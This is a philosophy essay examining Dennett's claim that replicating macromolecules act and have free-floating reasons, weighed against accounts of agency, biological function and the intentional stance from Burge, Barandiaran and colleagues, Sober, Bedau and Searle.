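Some philosophers think that whether a movement is an action depends on what sort of thing is moving, as well as on how the movement comes about. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) holds that the simplest agency is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism. The behaviour has to come from the organism's central capacities for behaviour and not just from one of its subsystems, but it requires neither consciousness nor any representation of a goal. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, can act in this sense. Your heartbeat is useful to you, but it is not your action because it comes only from a subsystem.

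Burge takes it for granted that there is an organism to do the acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to explain what makes something a whole in the first place. They set three conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to decide where it ends.
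- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- Normativity: it regulates that interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

Interactional asymmetry was the hardest to pin down. It can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Measures of statistical influence have trouble too, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how the two interact. In slightly simplified notation:

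dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p belongs to Q, during an interval T

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The equation for p breaks the symmetry. For a time, the system changes one of the conditions of the interaction, which the environment typically doesn't do. The diver does this when she pushes off from the edge, and after that gravity causes nearly all of her motion.

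Their full definition has two parts. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction, if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network as a whole also depends on conditions in its environment.
2. It modulates the interaction adaptively, which means that the change it makes helps to keep some of its own processes going.

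A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions because no norm of hers governs them. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the cat is the one acting. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis may benefit from the water without being the source of its movement. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients meets all three conditions.

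Replicators have difficulty passing these tests, because replicating is different from staying in existence. A strand of RNA, like a pebble, lasts until something breaks it. Copying it produces another strand but does nothing to preserve the original. Dennett writes that the early macromolecules were "even repairing themselves" (p. 20), but the RNAs that biochemists have replicated in the laboratory do not repair themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly decline to reduce agency to the "selfishness" of a replicating molecule, an allusion to Richard Dawkins's selfish genes.

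Dennett adapts a term from Aristotle and credits every living thing with a "nutritive soul", an organisation that regulates and protects the body (p. 25). But he thinks agency came first, in molecules that had no such organisation. The disagreement is therefore about whether something must have a self to preserve before it can act.

Some critics think the self-maintenance condition is too weak. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) class *Defining Agency* among the accounts that identify agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and object that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can also display stable behaviour. The thermostat is a poor counterexample because its user sets the norm and its switching does not help keep it in existence.

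A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising gas draws in fresh air. The definition doesn't make it very clear whether the flame is modulating its dealings with its surroundings or merely burning. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require anticipation, so that a system becomes an agent when it adjusts those dealings in light of possible futures. They note that there is no consensus on where the threshold lies.

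### Five cases, seven accounts

Most of these philosophers never considered the laboratory test cases, so the verdicts below mostly come from applying their definitions. The bacterium in the last column is swimming towards food.

| Account | Salt crystal | Shortened Qβ RNA | Whole Qβ virus | QT45 | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's four marks | No | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
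| Alvarez and Hyman: causes an event | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't do the copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson: intentional under some description | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frankfurt: the agent guides the movement | No | No | No | No | Arguably |
| Dretske: movement with an internal cause (behaviour) | Doubtful | No | In part | Arguably | Yes |
| Burge: coordinated behaviour of a whole organism | No | No | No | No | Probably |
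| Barandiaran and colleagues: adaptive self-maintenance | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The crystal acts only if Alvarez and Hyman are right, and then it acts by drawing particles out of the solution. Dretske's account is hard to apply because the attraction is between the crystal and the dissolved particles, and is no more inside the crystal than outside it. Clay might be a harder case than salt. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals pass on irregularities in their structure as they grow. If some irregularities made a crystal worse at growing, it could make harmful copying errors of the kind that interest Dennett.

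In copying, the replicase acts on the shortened Qβ RNA, much as a person might move a rat's paw. The RNA does bind the enzyme and can keep it from other work, which is enough for Alvarez and Hyman to count it as acting. Its lineage has one of Dennett's marks of agency, being open to error, but the strand has no control system of its own, and in the one deception it takes part in, it does the fooling rather than being fooled.

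The whole virus has all four marks, as expected, since Dennett took three of them from Eigen's description of a virus. It is harder to say which thing has them, because the selectivity that impressed Dennett belongs to the replicase, most of which comes from the bacterium.

Alvarez and Hyman raise a similar problem about people. They doubt that you cause the events in your brain that make your arm rise, and suspect that parts of your body do. By the same reasoning, the replicase, rather than the virus as a whole, copies the viral RNA. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes the virus for another reason. Outside a cell, the particle keeps no processes going, and inside one, it disassembles and relies on the cell's processes.

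The ribozyme QT45 joins building blocks itself, so it arguably behaves in Dretske's sense, provided that a change in the neighbouring molecules can count as its movement. But acid also changes its neighbours, and it isn't obvious how Dretske could include the ribozyme and exclude the acid. The problem on Frankfurt's account is that nothing corrects the ribozyme's course. When an excess of triplets kept the ribozymes unfolded, a chemist had to correct this.

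The self-maintenance account's verdict on QT45 is less final than it looks, because the account requires neither a membrane nor life. Lincoln and Joyce's two ribozymes, each of which makes the other, come fairly close to a network of mutually dependent processes, but they lack adaptive modulation. The version that multiplies only in the presence of theophylline responds to its surroundings, but its response neither secures more of the drug nor protects the network when the drug runs out.

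The accounts that require more than causation begin to agree when applied to the bacterium. *E. coli* changes how often its flagella reverse their rotation as the concentration of food around it changes, so it tends to move towards more food. If a current carries it away, the same mechanism tends to bring it back. This looks like Frankfurt's guidance, although one can ask whether the bacterium guides its own movement or only contains a mechanism that does, like the one that widens your pupils. It is hard to know what that difference would be in so small a creature.

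Levin and Dennett (2020), in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, complain that biologists' caution about calling such things agents "has gone too far". They have a good case for cells, but it doesn't extend to RNA, because a strand of RNA lacks the features that lead Burge and Barandiaran et al. to count a bacterium as an agent.

### "We never draw any lines"

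Dennett's general reply to anyone who asks where action begins is that evolution passes through borderline cases, and "We never draw any lines" (p. 200). He imagines settling on a definition of life and travelling back in time to see the first thing that satisfied it, which he names Adam the Protobacterium. Adam is undistinguished, and might even have had an atom-for-atom duplicate, Badam, that happened not to found anything. Dennett concludes that Adam earned its title only in retrospect, and that it is a mistake to look for the essential difference that made it the beginning of life (p. 201).

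The story works better for ancestors than for agents, because founding a line depends on what happens later, while being able to act doesn't. If Adam could act, so could Badam, whatever became of their descendants.

Peter Unger argued that our conventions for using words imply a "straddle pair" in every such series: two neighbouring items, the last to lack the property and the first to have it. Dennett sides with Peter van Inwagen, who thought this counted against the conventions (p. 201). Dennett is probably right that it would be silly to hunt for the pair, but a critic can deny that molecules act without relying on one.

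Such a critic can accept the whole evolutionary picture. Dennett's own pattern starts with things that "manifestly lack" a property and ends with things that manifestly have it, so only the cases in between are unclear. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, but a man with a full head of hair still isn't bald. Dennett says that a grain of sand is too simple to have a mind. He also allows that evolution leaves "lots of emptiness between clusters of actuality" (p. 202), so things alive today can be very different in kind even if an unbroken series of ancestors once connected them. The critic thinks that replicating RNA, like the grain of sand, is at the end of the series where the property is clearly missing, and pointing out that the series has no sharp break doesn't answer that objection.

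Taken by itself, the argument also proves too much. If small steps can extend some agency from bacteria to RNA, further small steps should extend it to clay crystals and eventually to salt. Dennett needs positive reasons for stopping at replicators, and his four marks are the only ones he has.

Dennett's refusal to draw lines is also hard to reconcile with his own sentence about the birth of agency, since "enough complexity" to act sounds very much like a line. Yet he is as relaxed about the purposes of Cairns-Smith's clay crystals, and of the moving patterns called gliders in the computer game Life, as he is about the functions of the first nucleotides (p. 201). If it makes no difference whether gliders have purposes, it is unclear why agency in RNA should be a discovery. The most charitable reading is that "birth" refers to a long stretch of time that included the first macromolecules.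 But then they are borderline cases, and it is too strong to write without qualification that they perform actions.

Continuity at one level of description does not rule out a real division at another. According to a review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge accepts that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but he still sees a "cut in nature" between mere sensation and perception. Burge is writing about perception, but someone could take the same view of action.

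A gradual history of agency can start from the simple precursors of cells rather than from molecules. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces one from these self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

Dennett would probably object to any definition meant to capture what agency really is. "Nothing complicated enough to be really interesting could have an essence", he writes (p. 201). *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends such an essence, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A bacterium would have trouble meeting that requirement, and a ribozyme would have even more. Dennett's remark doesn't show that the requirement is wrong, because a property can arise by imperceptible steps and still provide the explanation once it exists.

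Refusing to draw lines has some use, because it lets us credit things with agency without first identifying the earliest agent, and it makes "in part" a reasonable verdict in the table. The refusal would be more persuasive for something between QT45 and a bacterium, such as a compartment full of ribozymes that copied one another and also kept the compartment intact, because nobody could say with much confidence which side of the line it belonged on.

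## Reasons that nobody has

Dennett's claim that there are reasons for what macromolecules do can be true even if macromolecules never act. A heart performs no actions, yet there is a reason why it pumps. If Dennett is right, we can ask why a virus carries a certain gene and get the same kind of answer as when we ask why a ship carries lifeboats, although the lifeboats, unlike the gene, are there because someone thought about them.

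He calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason that explains a trait or behaviour though nobody has represented it.

### From broken wings to termite castles

Dennett introduced the term "free-floating rationale" in 1983, in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, a paper on how to describe animal behaviour. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes the main example at length. When a predator approaches the nest, many ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing and lure it away from the chicks. Dennett writes out what a bird would have to think if it meant to deceive: the chicks can't be protected, the predator will find them unless something distracts it, and it would chase an adult that seemed unable to fly. He doubts that any bird thinks this, and considers it more likely that the bird just feels an urge to act this way.

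But the bird's dance evolved because it deceives predators, so Dennett keeps the reason and moves it "from the individual to the evolving genotype". He asks who recognised the rationale if the bird and its ancestors didn't, and answers that Mother Nature did, "that is to say: nobody". He adds that the rationale lets us make predictions. For example, we shouldn't expect moths to have eye spots on their wings where their predators include bats but no birds, because a visual trick doesn't work on a hunter with poor sight.

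Dennett applied the idea to molecules in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). His example is a synthetase, an enzyme that helps to put the right amino acid in the right place in a protein. Some amino acids are very alike, but the error rate is only about 1 in 3,000. A biochemistry textbook explained that the enzyme "corrects its own errors". The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg pointed out that the enzyme doesn't recognise an error as an error. Dennett agrees, but replies that the proofreading evolved only because the things it removes are errors. He compares enzymes to lowly soldiers who do what they must for a reason they don't know.

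In a later essay, "The Evolution of Reasons", Dennett separates two senses of "why". A "how come?" question is about the process that produced something, and a "what for?" question is about its purpose. Planets are round because gravity pulled them into that shape, and their roundness has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round so that they roll. Dennett thinks evolution began in a world with only "how come?" answers and arrived at "what for?" answers. Natural selection finds reasons without a mind, an ability he calls "competence without comprehension".

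The phrase became a theme of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where he compares a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. They look alike, but Gaudí planned his building in advance, whereas no termite planned the castle. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this contrast brings back the foresighted designer whom Darwin had removed, and points out that Dennett himself likens the brain to a termite colony. Dennett can accept the likeness because he thinks comprehension, including Gaudí's, is made of parts that comprehend nothing, such as neurons.

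Creatures can therefore have reasons to different degrees. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, and Dennett wonders how much of the rationale is the chick's own and how much is free-floating. In the case of an enzyme, all of the rationale is free-floating.

### The argument in four steps

Dennett's case has roughly four premises, though he doesn't number them. The virus Qβ can help illustrate them. It has a gene for a coat protein, and many copies of that protein form a shell around the viral RNA.

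1. A variant spreads because of one of its effects. Viral RNA with a working coat gene left more descendants than RNA without one, because the coat protected it on the way to the next bacterium.
2. That effect then explains why the variant is there. Today's viruses have the gene because it protected their ancestors' RNA.
3. An explanation by benefit gives a reason. The gene is there *in order to* protect the RNA.
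4. A reason need not be represented by anyone.

Therefore there is a reason for the coat gene, and nobody has to have it.

The first three steps are close to the selected-effects account, a standard philosophical theory of biological function. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, traces it to Larry Wright in the 1970s and says Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander refined it. In the account's usual form, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for doing in the past.

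### Which effect did the work?

Dennett admits that some features have no reason. Many large biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed version, but living things use only one. He thinks this was probably an accident that selection then made permanent (*Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, p. 199). By contrast, many molecular complexes are symmetrical for a reason. When a complex consists of identical parts, a change that improves one part improves them all, so symmetrical complexes had an advantage (p. 198).

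In a footnote, Dennett passes on a story about engineers who built a prototype with two circuit boards. The top board kept sagging, so they jammed a brass doorknob between the two. One of the engineers later opened a factory-made unit and found an exact, precisely milled copy of the doorknob. The unit needed a spacer, but there was no reason for it to be shaped like a doorknob.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini make a much more general objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so any animal that left more offspring because it had a pumping heart also had a thumping one. A breeder could select for the pumping and not the noise by having only the pumping in mind, but natural selection has no mind. They conclude that nothing about natural selection settles which of two linked effects a trait was selected for. If so, there is no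 fact about which effect made the variant spread, which undermines the first premise.

The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober describes a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones. A small red ball would have got through, and a big green one would not. This is true whether or not anyone tries those balls, and the toy has no mind.

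We can treat the coat protein the same way. Besides enclosing the RNA, it binds near the start of the replicase gene and shuts down production of the viral part of the replicase late in an infection. One protein normally produces both effects, but a mutation might weaken either one alone. If both kinds of mutation hurt the virus, there would be two reasons for the gene.

The objection is stronger when the effects always occur together in the environment. Suppose that every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly. Did selection favour catching flies or catching small dark moving things? Dennett accepts that such questions may have no answer. When more than one reading of a function is well supported, he says, "there is no fact of the matter", and he takes the same view of what people's thoughts mean. Millikan agrees with him about a lot, but writes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*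 that they disagree on this point. Dennett interprets even nature's designs through the intentional stance, so for him there is always some freedom in reading nature's purposes.

*Does teleology hang on in Venice* proposes giving up the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for". We could then say that a trait spread through selection, and anything further would be about how we describe it. I think Sober's toy rules this out, since a ball's size affects whether it falls through and its colour doesn't. But Dennett has to accept that reasons in nature can be vague. A person can want flies without wanting small dark moving things. Selection can be that precise only if the difference has affected survival.

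### Reasons in hindsight

The second premise can sound like backwards causation. The first coat gene arose before it had protected anything, so protection can't explain how it arose.

Dennett doesn't claim that it does. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he says that selection can only filter the variants that happen to turn up. It has no foresight and guarantees nothing, and there are "only the rationales of hindsight". The protective effect explains why the gene is still there many generations later. This is the same retroactive endorsement he described for double-stranded DNA.

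A drawback of this answer is that the first bearer of a trait has no reason for it. Sober supposes that the first Stegosaurus with fins on its back got them from a mutation, and that they turned out to be good for cooling. He prefers to say that the fins were adaptations only in later animals, though he considers calling them an adaptation in the first one because of what happened later. If he is right, the first replicating molecule had no reason for anything it did, though its descendants may have had reasons for doing exactly the same things.

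### Crystals that gain nothing

In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, Bedau (1991) argues that a variant can spread because of one of its effects without being *for* anything. His example is clay crystals that replicate and undergo natural selection in a world without life.

Richard Dawkins described how a type of clay might spread by damming streams. Shallow pools form behind the dams and dry out in the summer, and the wind carries the dust to other streams, where it seeds more clay of the same type. The damming explains why there is so much of this clay. But it would be odd to say that the clay has its sticky texture *in order to* dam streams, because nothing is good or bad for clay. Bedau holds that selection gives a trait a purpose only if something can benefit from it.

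In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen suggests that a defender of the selected-effects theory could respond that only parts of living things have functions. That excludes the crystals, but Dennett can't use this response because it also excludes his macromolecules, which he says aren't alive.

Babcock, by contrast, accepts functions in lifeless nature. He starts from rocks on a beach, which the waves grind together until the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain. Critics objected that Justin Garson's version of the selected-effects account, which doesn't require reproduction, would make hardness a function of the rocks. Garson answered that the rocks interact too little to form a population. But Pierrick Bourrat points to Darwin's example of two plants on the edge of a desert, where a drought can select between them even though they don't compete or interact at all. Babcock concludes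 that functions come in degrees and that minerals have some.

This is consistent but awkward for Dennett. If beach rocks are hard for a reason, then reasons are much older than replicators, and we learn little about how agency began from finding them in RNA. Dennett mentions Bedau's article in a footnote, but says only that it arrives at "a somewhat different destination" (*Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, p. 201).

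Dennett's best answer would probably be that replicators can benefit because their lines can flourish or die out. He used this idea to explain how a copying mistake could be a mistake. But the lines of Bedau's clay crystals can die out too, and if that isn't bad for clay, it is hard to see why it would be bad for RNA. Organisms are better candidates for benefiting, because they have to keep themselves going and many things help or hinder them.

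Nguyen describes a case in which there is benefit but no selection. He imagines the first living cell that biologists build from scratch and calls it Eve. One part of Eve takes in resources and uses them to keep the cell alive. That seems to be the part's function, even though Eve has no ancestors. To rule out the builders' intentions as the source of the function, Nguyen imagines a biologist, Alice, who hits her head and then confuses the part that handles metabolism with the part that stores information. She still remembers how to put the molecules together, and builds an exact duplicate of Eve. In the duplicate, the first part still has the function of metabolism, although Alice meant it to store information.

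A defender of selected effects can insist that a brand-new cell has no functions yet, and Nguyen has little besides intuition to answer this with. But I find the intuition hard to resist. Together with Bedau's crystals, it suggests that purpose depends more on benefit than on a history of selection. If so, Dennett's third premise is weakest for bare replicators, where he most wants it to hold. They have a "what for" only in the thin sense that some effect of theirs explains why their line persists.

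### A reason without an owner

We normally speak of reasons as things people have. Benzon thinks the rationale of the broken-wing display is an idea in the minds of those who study birds. The idea corresponds to a real pattern involving the bird, the chicks and the predator, but he argues that calling it a free-floating rationale treats the pattern as an extra thing. In a second post, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), he adds that the term is redundant because we can predict just as much from the pattern alone.

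Dennett had replied to this sort of worry in "The Evolution of Reasons", where he wrote that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity. Asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate with them.

It's a good comparison. A centre of gravity isn't a further part of a boat and exerts no force of its own, but you can use it to predict whether the boat will tip over without tracking every plank. A rationale is useful in a similar way. The bird's dance and the moth's eye spots have almost nothing in common mechanically, but both fool predators. So Benzon is right that the rationale is nothing over and above the pattern, but Dennett can accept this, because he only needs the pattern to have existed before anyone noticed it.

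Rust may be the reason why a bridge collapsed, but the bridge didn't collapse for a reason in the way a person might leave a party for one. A free-floating rationale is more than a cause like rust, because it concerns what something is good for, but less than the person's reason for leaving, because no one acts on it. Mother Nature doesn't have the rationale in any serious sense either. Von Bülow (2014) argues in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs don't help explain selection, since she simply does what she "desires".

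### The coat gene in a test tube

When Spiegelman's group replicated Qβ RNA without bacteria, the coat gene lost its use and only made each strand slower to copy, so strands without it took over.

On the selected-effects account, the gene was still for protecting the RNA in the first tube, before any strand had lost the gene, because moving a virus to a laboratory doesn't change its past. The gene kept its function even where it wasn't needed, as a lifeboat does when the ship is in dry dock.

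Dennett draws a comparison with the "two-bitser", a device in a vending machine that accepts US quarters and rejects most other things. It accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas equally well, because the coins have the same size, weight and metal. The first balboa it accepts in Panama counts as a correct detection if the local Pepsi franchise-holder picked the device to detect balboas, but not if someone sent it there by mistake. Being chosen for that job gives the device a new purpose without changing anything inside it.

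The coat gene kept only its old purpose, which it had no way to fulfil, and then it disappeared. The parts of the RNA that bind the replicase kept their old function. The shortness of the strands, however, acquired a reason in the tubes. The first deletion was an accident, but once short strands had taken over, it was true that they were short because short strands are quicker to copy.

Linked effects also arise here. Every strand without the coat gene was shorter, so selection could have favored either lacking the gene or being short. An experimenter could test this by replacing the gene with a meaningless stretch of the same length. If the new strands replicated no faster than the originals, selection favored being short. The question clearly has an answer, though the result might be a little messy because the new stretch could change how the RNA folds and how well the enzyme binds it.

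It is less clear that nobody had this reason. Spiegelman's group chose the transfer times and wanted to see what fast multiplication would do to the RNA. But they didn't choose any particular deletion, so the reason for each one was still free-floating. The ribozyme QT45 is a worse example for Dennett. Chemists wanted strands that could join pieces of RNA and kept the ones that could, so the reason QT45 joins RNA is largely theirs.

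### The molecule or the lineage

No strand in these experiments ever changed what it did. A strand with a coat gene folded up, bound the replicase and served as a template for as long as it lasted, and it never dropped the gene. Some of its copies lacked the gene, and these left more copies of themselves than those that had it. The mixture therefore changed from tube to tube as the reasons changed.

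A person who carries an umbrella because of the rain leaves it at home when the forecast improves. This responsiveness is a large part of what makes the reason hers. Molecules can respond to chemicals around them, but they don't respond to reasons in this way. Joyce's modified ribozymes multiply only when the drug theophylline is present, but they would still need it if this dependence stopped benefiting them. Qβ replicase copies the shortened RNA very efficiently, although in an infected cell this would waste the enzyme and harm the virus.

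So if anything responds to the reasons, it is the lineage. Dennett's earlier work supports this. In 1983 he moved the rationale to the evolving genotype, and in 1988 he wrote that natural selection, not the enzyme, "recognizes" the reason for what the enzyme does. His later statement that "there are reasons for what macromolecules do" is compatible with this, since it leaves open whose reasons they are. But it comes right after the claim that macromolecules perform actions, so it is easy to assume that the reasons help to make them agents. On Davidson's account they can't, because an intentional action is one that the agent's own reasons explain.

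In a note to the 1988 essay, Dennett takes up an idea of Jonathan Schull's and suggests that we could describe parts of a species as "evaluating" design options and reporting back to the gene pool. The agent might then be the lineage, but a lineage of RNA does very little. An enzyme copies each strand, and the lineage "responds" only in the sense that some strands leave more copies than others. Even if that difference in copying were enough for agency, agency would have begun with populations of molecules, whereas Dennett said that it began with the molecules.

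Using reasons to tell actions from effects raises a further difficulty. A strand of RNA could form by chance and be identical, nucleotide for nucleotide, to one with a long history of selection. If reasons come from past selection, only the strand with that history would do what it does for a reason. So if reasons made the difference, that strand would be acting and the other merely having effects, even though both do the same chemistry.

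Dennett could answer that the newcomer has its reason straight away. Near the end of the 1988 essay, he says it is better to infer a thing's function from what it is good at than from the history of its design. But earlier in the essay, he makes the two-bitser's job in Panama depend on whether anyone selected it for that job. A thing can also easily be good at a job it doesn't have. A two-bitser would make a decent doorstop, but holding doors open isn't its function until someone uses it that way.

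## Whether quasi-agency is real or a way of speaking

If a strand of RNA acts only by the more generous definitions, and has reasons only in the sense that selection kept what worked, "agency" may be just a vivid word for what it does, though Dennett wouldn't quite accept this. He thinks that treating something as an agent is a way of predicting it, and that when the predictions are right, there is a real pattern behind them.

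### One thermostat, three stances

Suppose you set a thermostat to 20°C and the room cools to 18°C. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what happens next.

From the physical stance, you predict what a thermostat will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Two bonded strips of different metals shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the pair bends until it touches an electrical contact, and the current turns on the boiler. From the design stance, you assume that the thermostat will do its job of keeping the room near the set temperature, so you expect it to switch the heating on. You needn't know whether it contains metal strips or a chip. From the intentional stance, you treat the thermostat as a rational agent. You assume that it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that the room is at 18°C, so you expect it to switch the heating on.

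Each step up from the physical stance makes prediction easier but riskier. If dirt keeps a thermostat's contact from closing, only the physical stance predicts the result correctly. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the room goes cold. You can explain this by saying that the sensor measures only the air around it, or that the thermostat has a false belief about the room, but mentioning belief adds almost nothing. That may be why Dennett calls thermostats only "simple pseudoagents".

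The intentional stance is far more useful with a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from its circuits, but you can narrow them down by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett admits in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which leaves about three in a position with 30.

All three stances can also be applied to the virus Qβ. From the physical stance, a chemist can describe how its replicase binds one kind of RNA and not others. From the design stance, with natural selection in place of an engineer, the enzyme's job is to copy viral RNA. Eigen took the intentional stance when he wrote that the enzyme "sees" a password. The three stances give the same predictions, so we can't use those predictions to decide whether there is any agency in the virus.

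### Squares in the noise

Dennett compares beliefs and free-floating rationales to centres of gravity, which are useful for prediction. He contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it is hard to imagine using it to predict anything. We can ask whether quasi-agency is more like a centre of gravity or the lost sock center.

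To make the question more precise, Dennett prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives a row of five black squares. It then added noise, ranging from 1 to 50 per cent across the frames. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a frame as containing a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer than 900 bits, whether or not anyone can find that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

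To estimate the lengths, suppose that noise flips some of the dots and that you send the rule for the squares with a list of the wrong dots. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 1 per cent noise, nine dots are wrong and the list takes 90 bits. At 10 per cent, 90 dots are wrong and the list alone takes 900 bits, so this method is no shorter than sending every dot.

Better codes exist, however. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the limit. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, the best possible code needs on average this many bits per dot:

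H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

These figures do not include the bits needed to state the rule for the squares. At 33 per cent noise the best code saves 77 bits, so the squares are a real pattern only if the rule takes fewer than 77 bits. At 50 per cent noise the best code saves nothing, so the squares are no longer a real pattern.

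You can't shorten the description by naming a frame "F" and sending one letter, because a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and Dennett points out that those names would be 900 bits long. But he allows inexact descriptions. If you only care about the squares, "squares with 25 per cent noise" is enough, whichever dots are wrong.

Dennett calls his position on beliefs "mild realism". It is weaker than Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain, and stronger than Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs. If mild realism is right about beliefs, a similar position could be possible for molecular agents.

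### Does the virus pass?

When Qβ infects a cell, its RNA is one strand among some 10,000. Listing whether the replicase copies each strand would take about 10,000 bits. Identifying the one viral strand by number takes 14 bits, plus a few words to explain what the number means. The pattern is real because it allows this much shorter description.

We can say, as Eigen does, that the enzyme copies whatever shows the password. We can also say that the enzyme copies RNA that it binds well and that ends in C-C-A. This chemical description doesn't list every atom, so it is about as short as the agent description.

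The chemical description also predicts more, including that a strand without the final A will be a poor template and that a much shorter strand will do well if it keeps the features the enzyme binds. Someone who knew only that the enzyme looks for its own virus's RNA would expect it to ignore a strand with 83 per cent of the genome missing. They could add afterwards that this strand fools the enzyme, but that would be recording an exception, like adding one more wrong dot to the list.

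The agent description works better for predicting change over many generations. If you think of the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes as wanting to multiply quickly and no longer needing to infect anything, you can predict that it will lose the genes for infection, even if you know none of the sequence. No one could predict this by following individual reactions. But "strands that take less time to copy will become more common" yields the same prediction without mentioning wanting.

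Dennett's test is also very easy to pass. A salt crystal passes it better than any virus, because one short rule gives the positions of trillions of particles. Passing the test shows only that a pattern exists. To show that the pattern is one of agency, a description in terms of goals would have to capture something that other descriptions miss.

Dennett could answer that he never said the other descriptions had to fail. He expects several descriptions to fit the same data, some more efficient than others, and any description more efficient than the dot-by-dot list describes a real pattern. On that view the virus's quasi-agency is real, but calling it real commits us to very little.

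### Thirsty lawns and the robot of 2401

John Searle thinks that no amount of predictive success would make such descriptions literally true. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three remarks: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". His own thirst has intrinsic intentionality, because it is really directed at drinking. The French sentence has derived intentionality, because it means something only through people's use of it. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which for Searle is not a kind of intentionality but a way of talking as if the lawn had some.

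Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which he ties to consciousness, from the "as-if" kind we attribute to a lawn when we call it thirsty. He warns that without this distinction everything would have a mind, and water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. By his standard, Eigen's enzyme "sees" a password only in the sense that a lawn is thirsty, so quasi-agency is not even a modest form of agency.

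Dennett has a good answer about the water. In "True Believers" (1981), he considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern predicts that it will stay put, which we already knew. For water, the intentional stance predicts less accurately than physics. An agent that wanted to reach the valley would climb over a low ridge, whereas water stops behind it and forms a pond.

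His more ambitious reply is that our own intentionality is derived too. In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", Dennett grants that an encyclopedia has meaning only because people wrote it and use it, even if we put it into a computer that answers questions. He claims nothing more for the coin checker in his vending machine, where the same Panamanian coin is fake or genuine depending on the machine's job. Fodor told him that the machine was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett realised that this was their real disagreement, since he thinks people are in the same position as the machine.

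Dennett imagines a man called Jones who knows horses well. Someone takes him to a planet with "schmorses", which look just like horses but aren't. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Fodor and Searle hold that there must be a fact about which thought he has, even if we can't find it out. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about Jones than about the coin checker.

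He then asks you to suppose that you want to see the 25th century and have to hibernate until 2401, in a capsule that needs energy and protection for more than 400 years. A fixed installation can't move if someone decides to build a road through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee every situation, so the robot has to form plans you never thought of, though all its purposes still derive from yours. Following Richard Dawkins, Dennett argues that our bodies are likewise survival machines that natural selection built for genes, so if derived purposes aren't real, ours aren't either.

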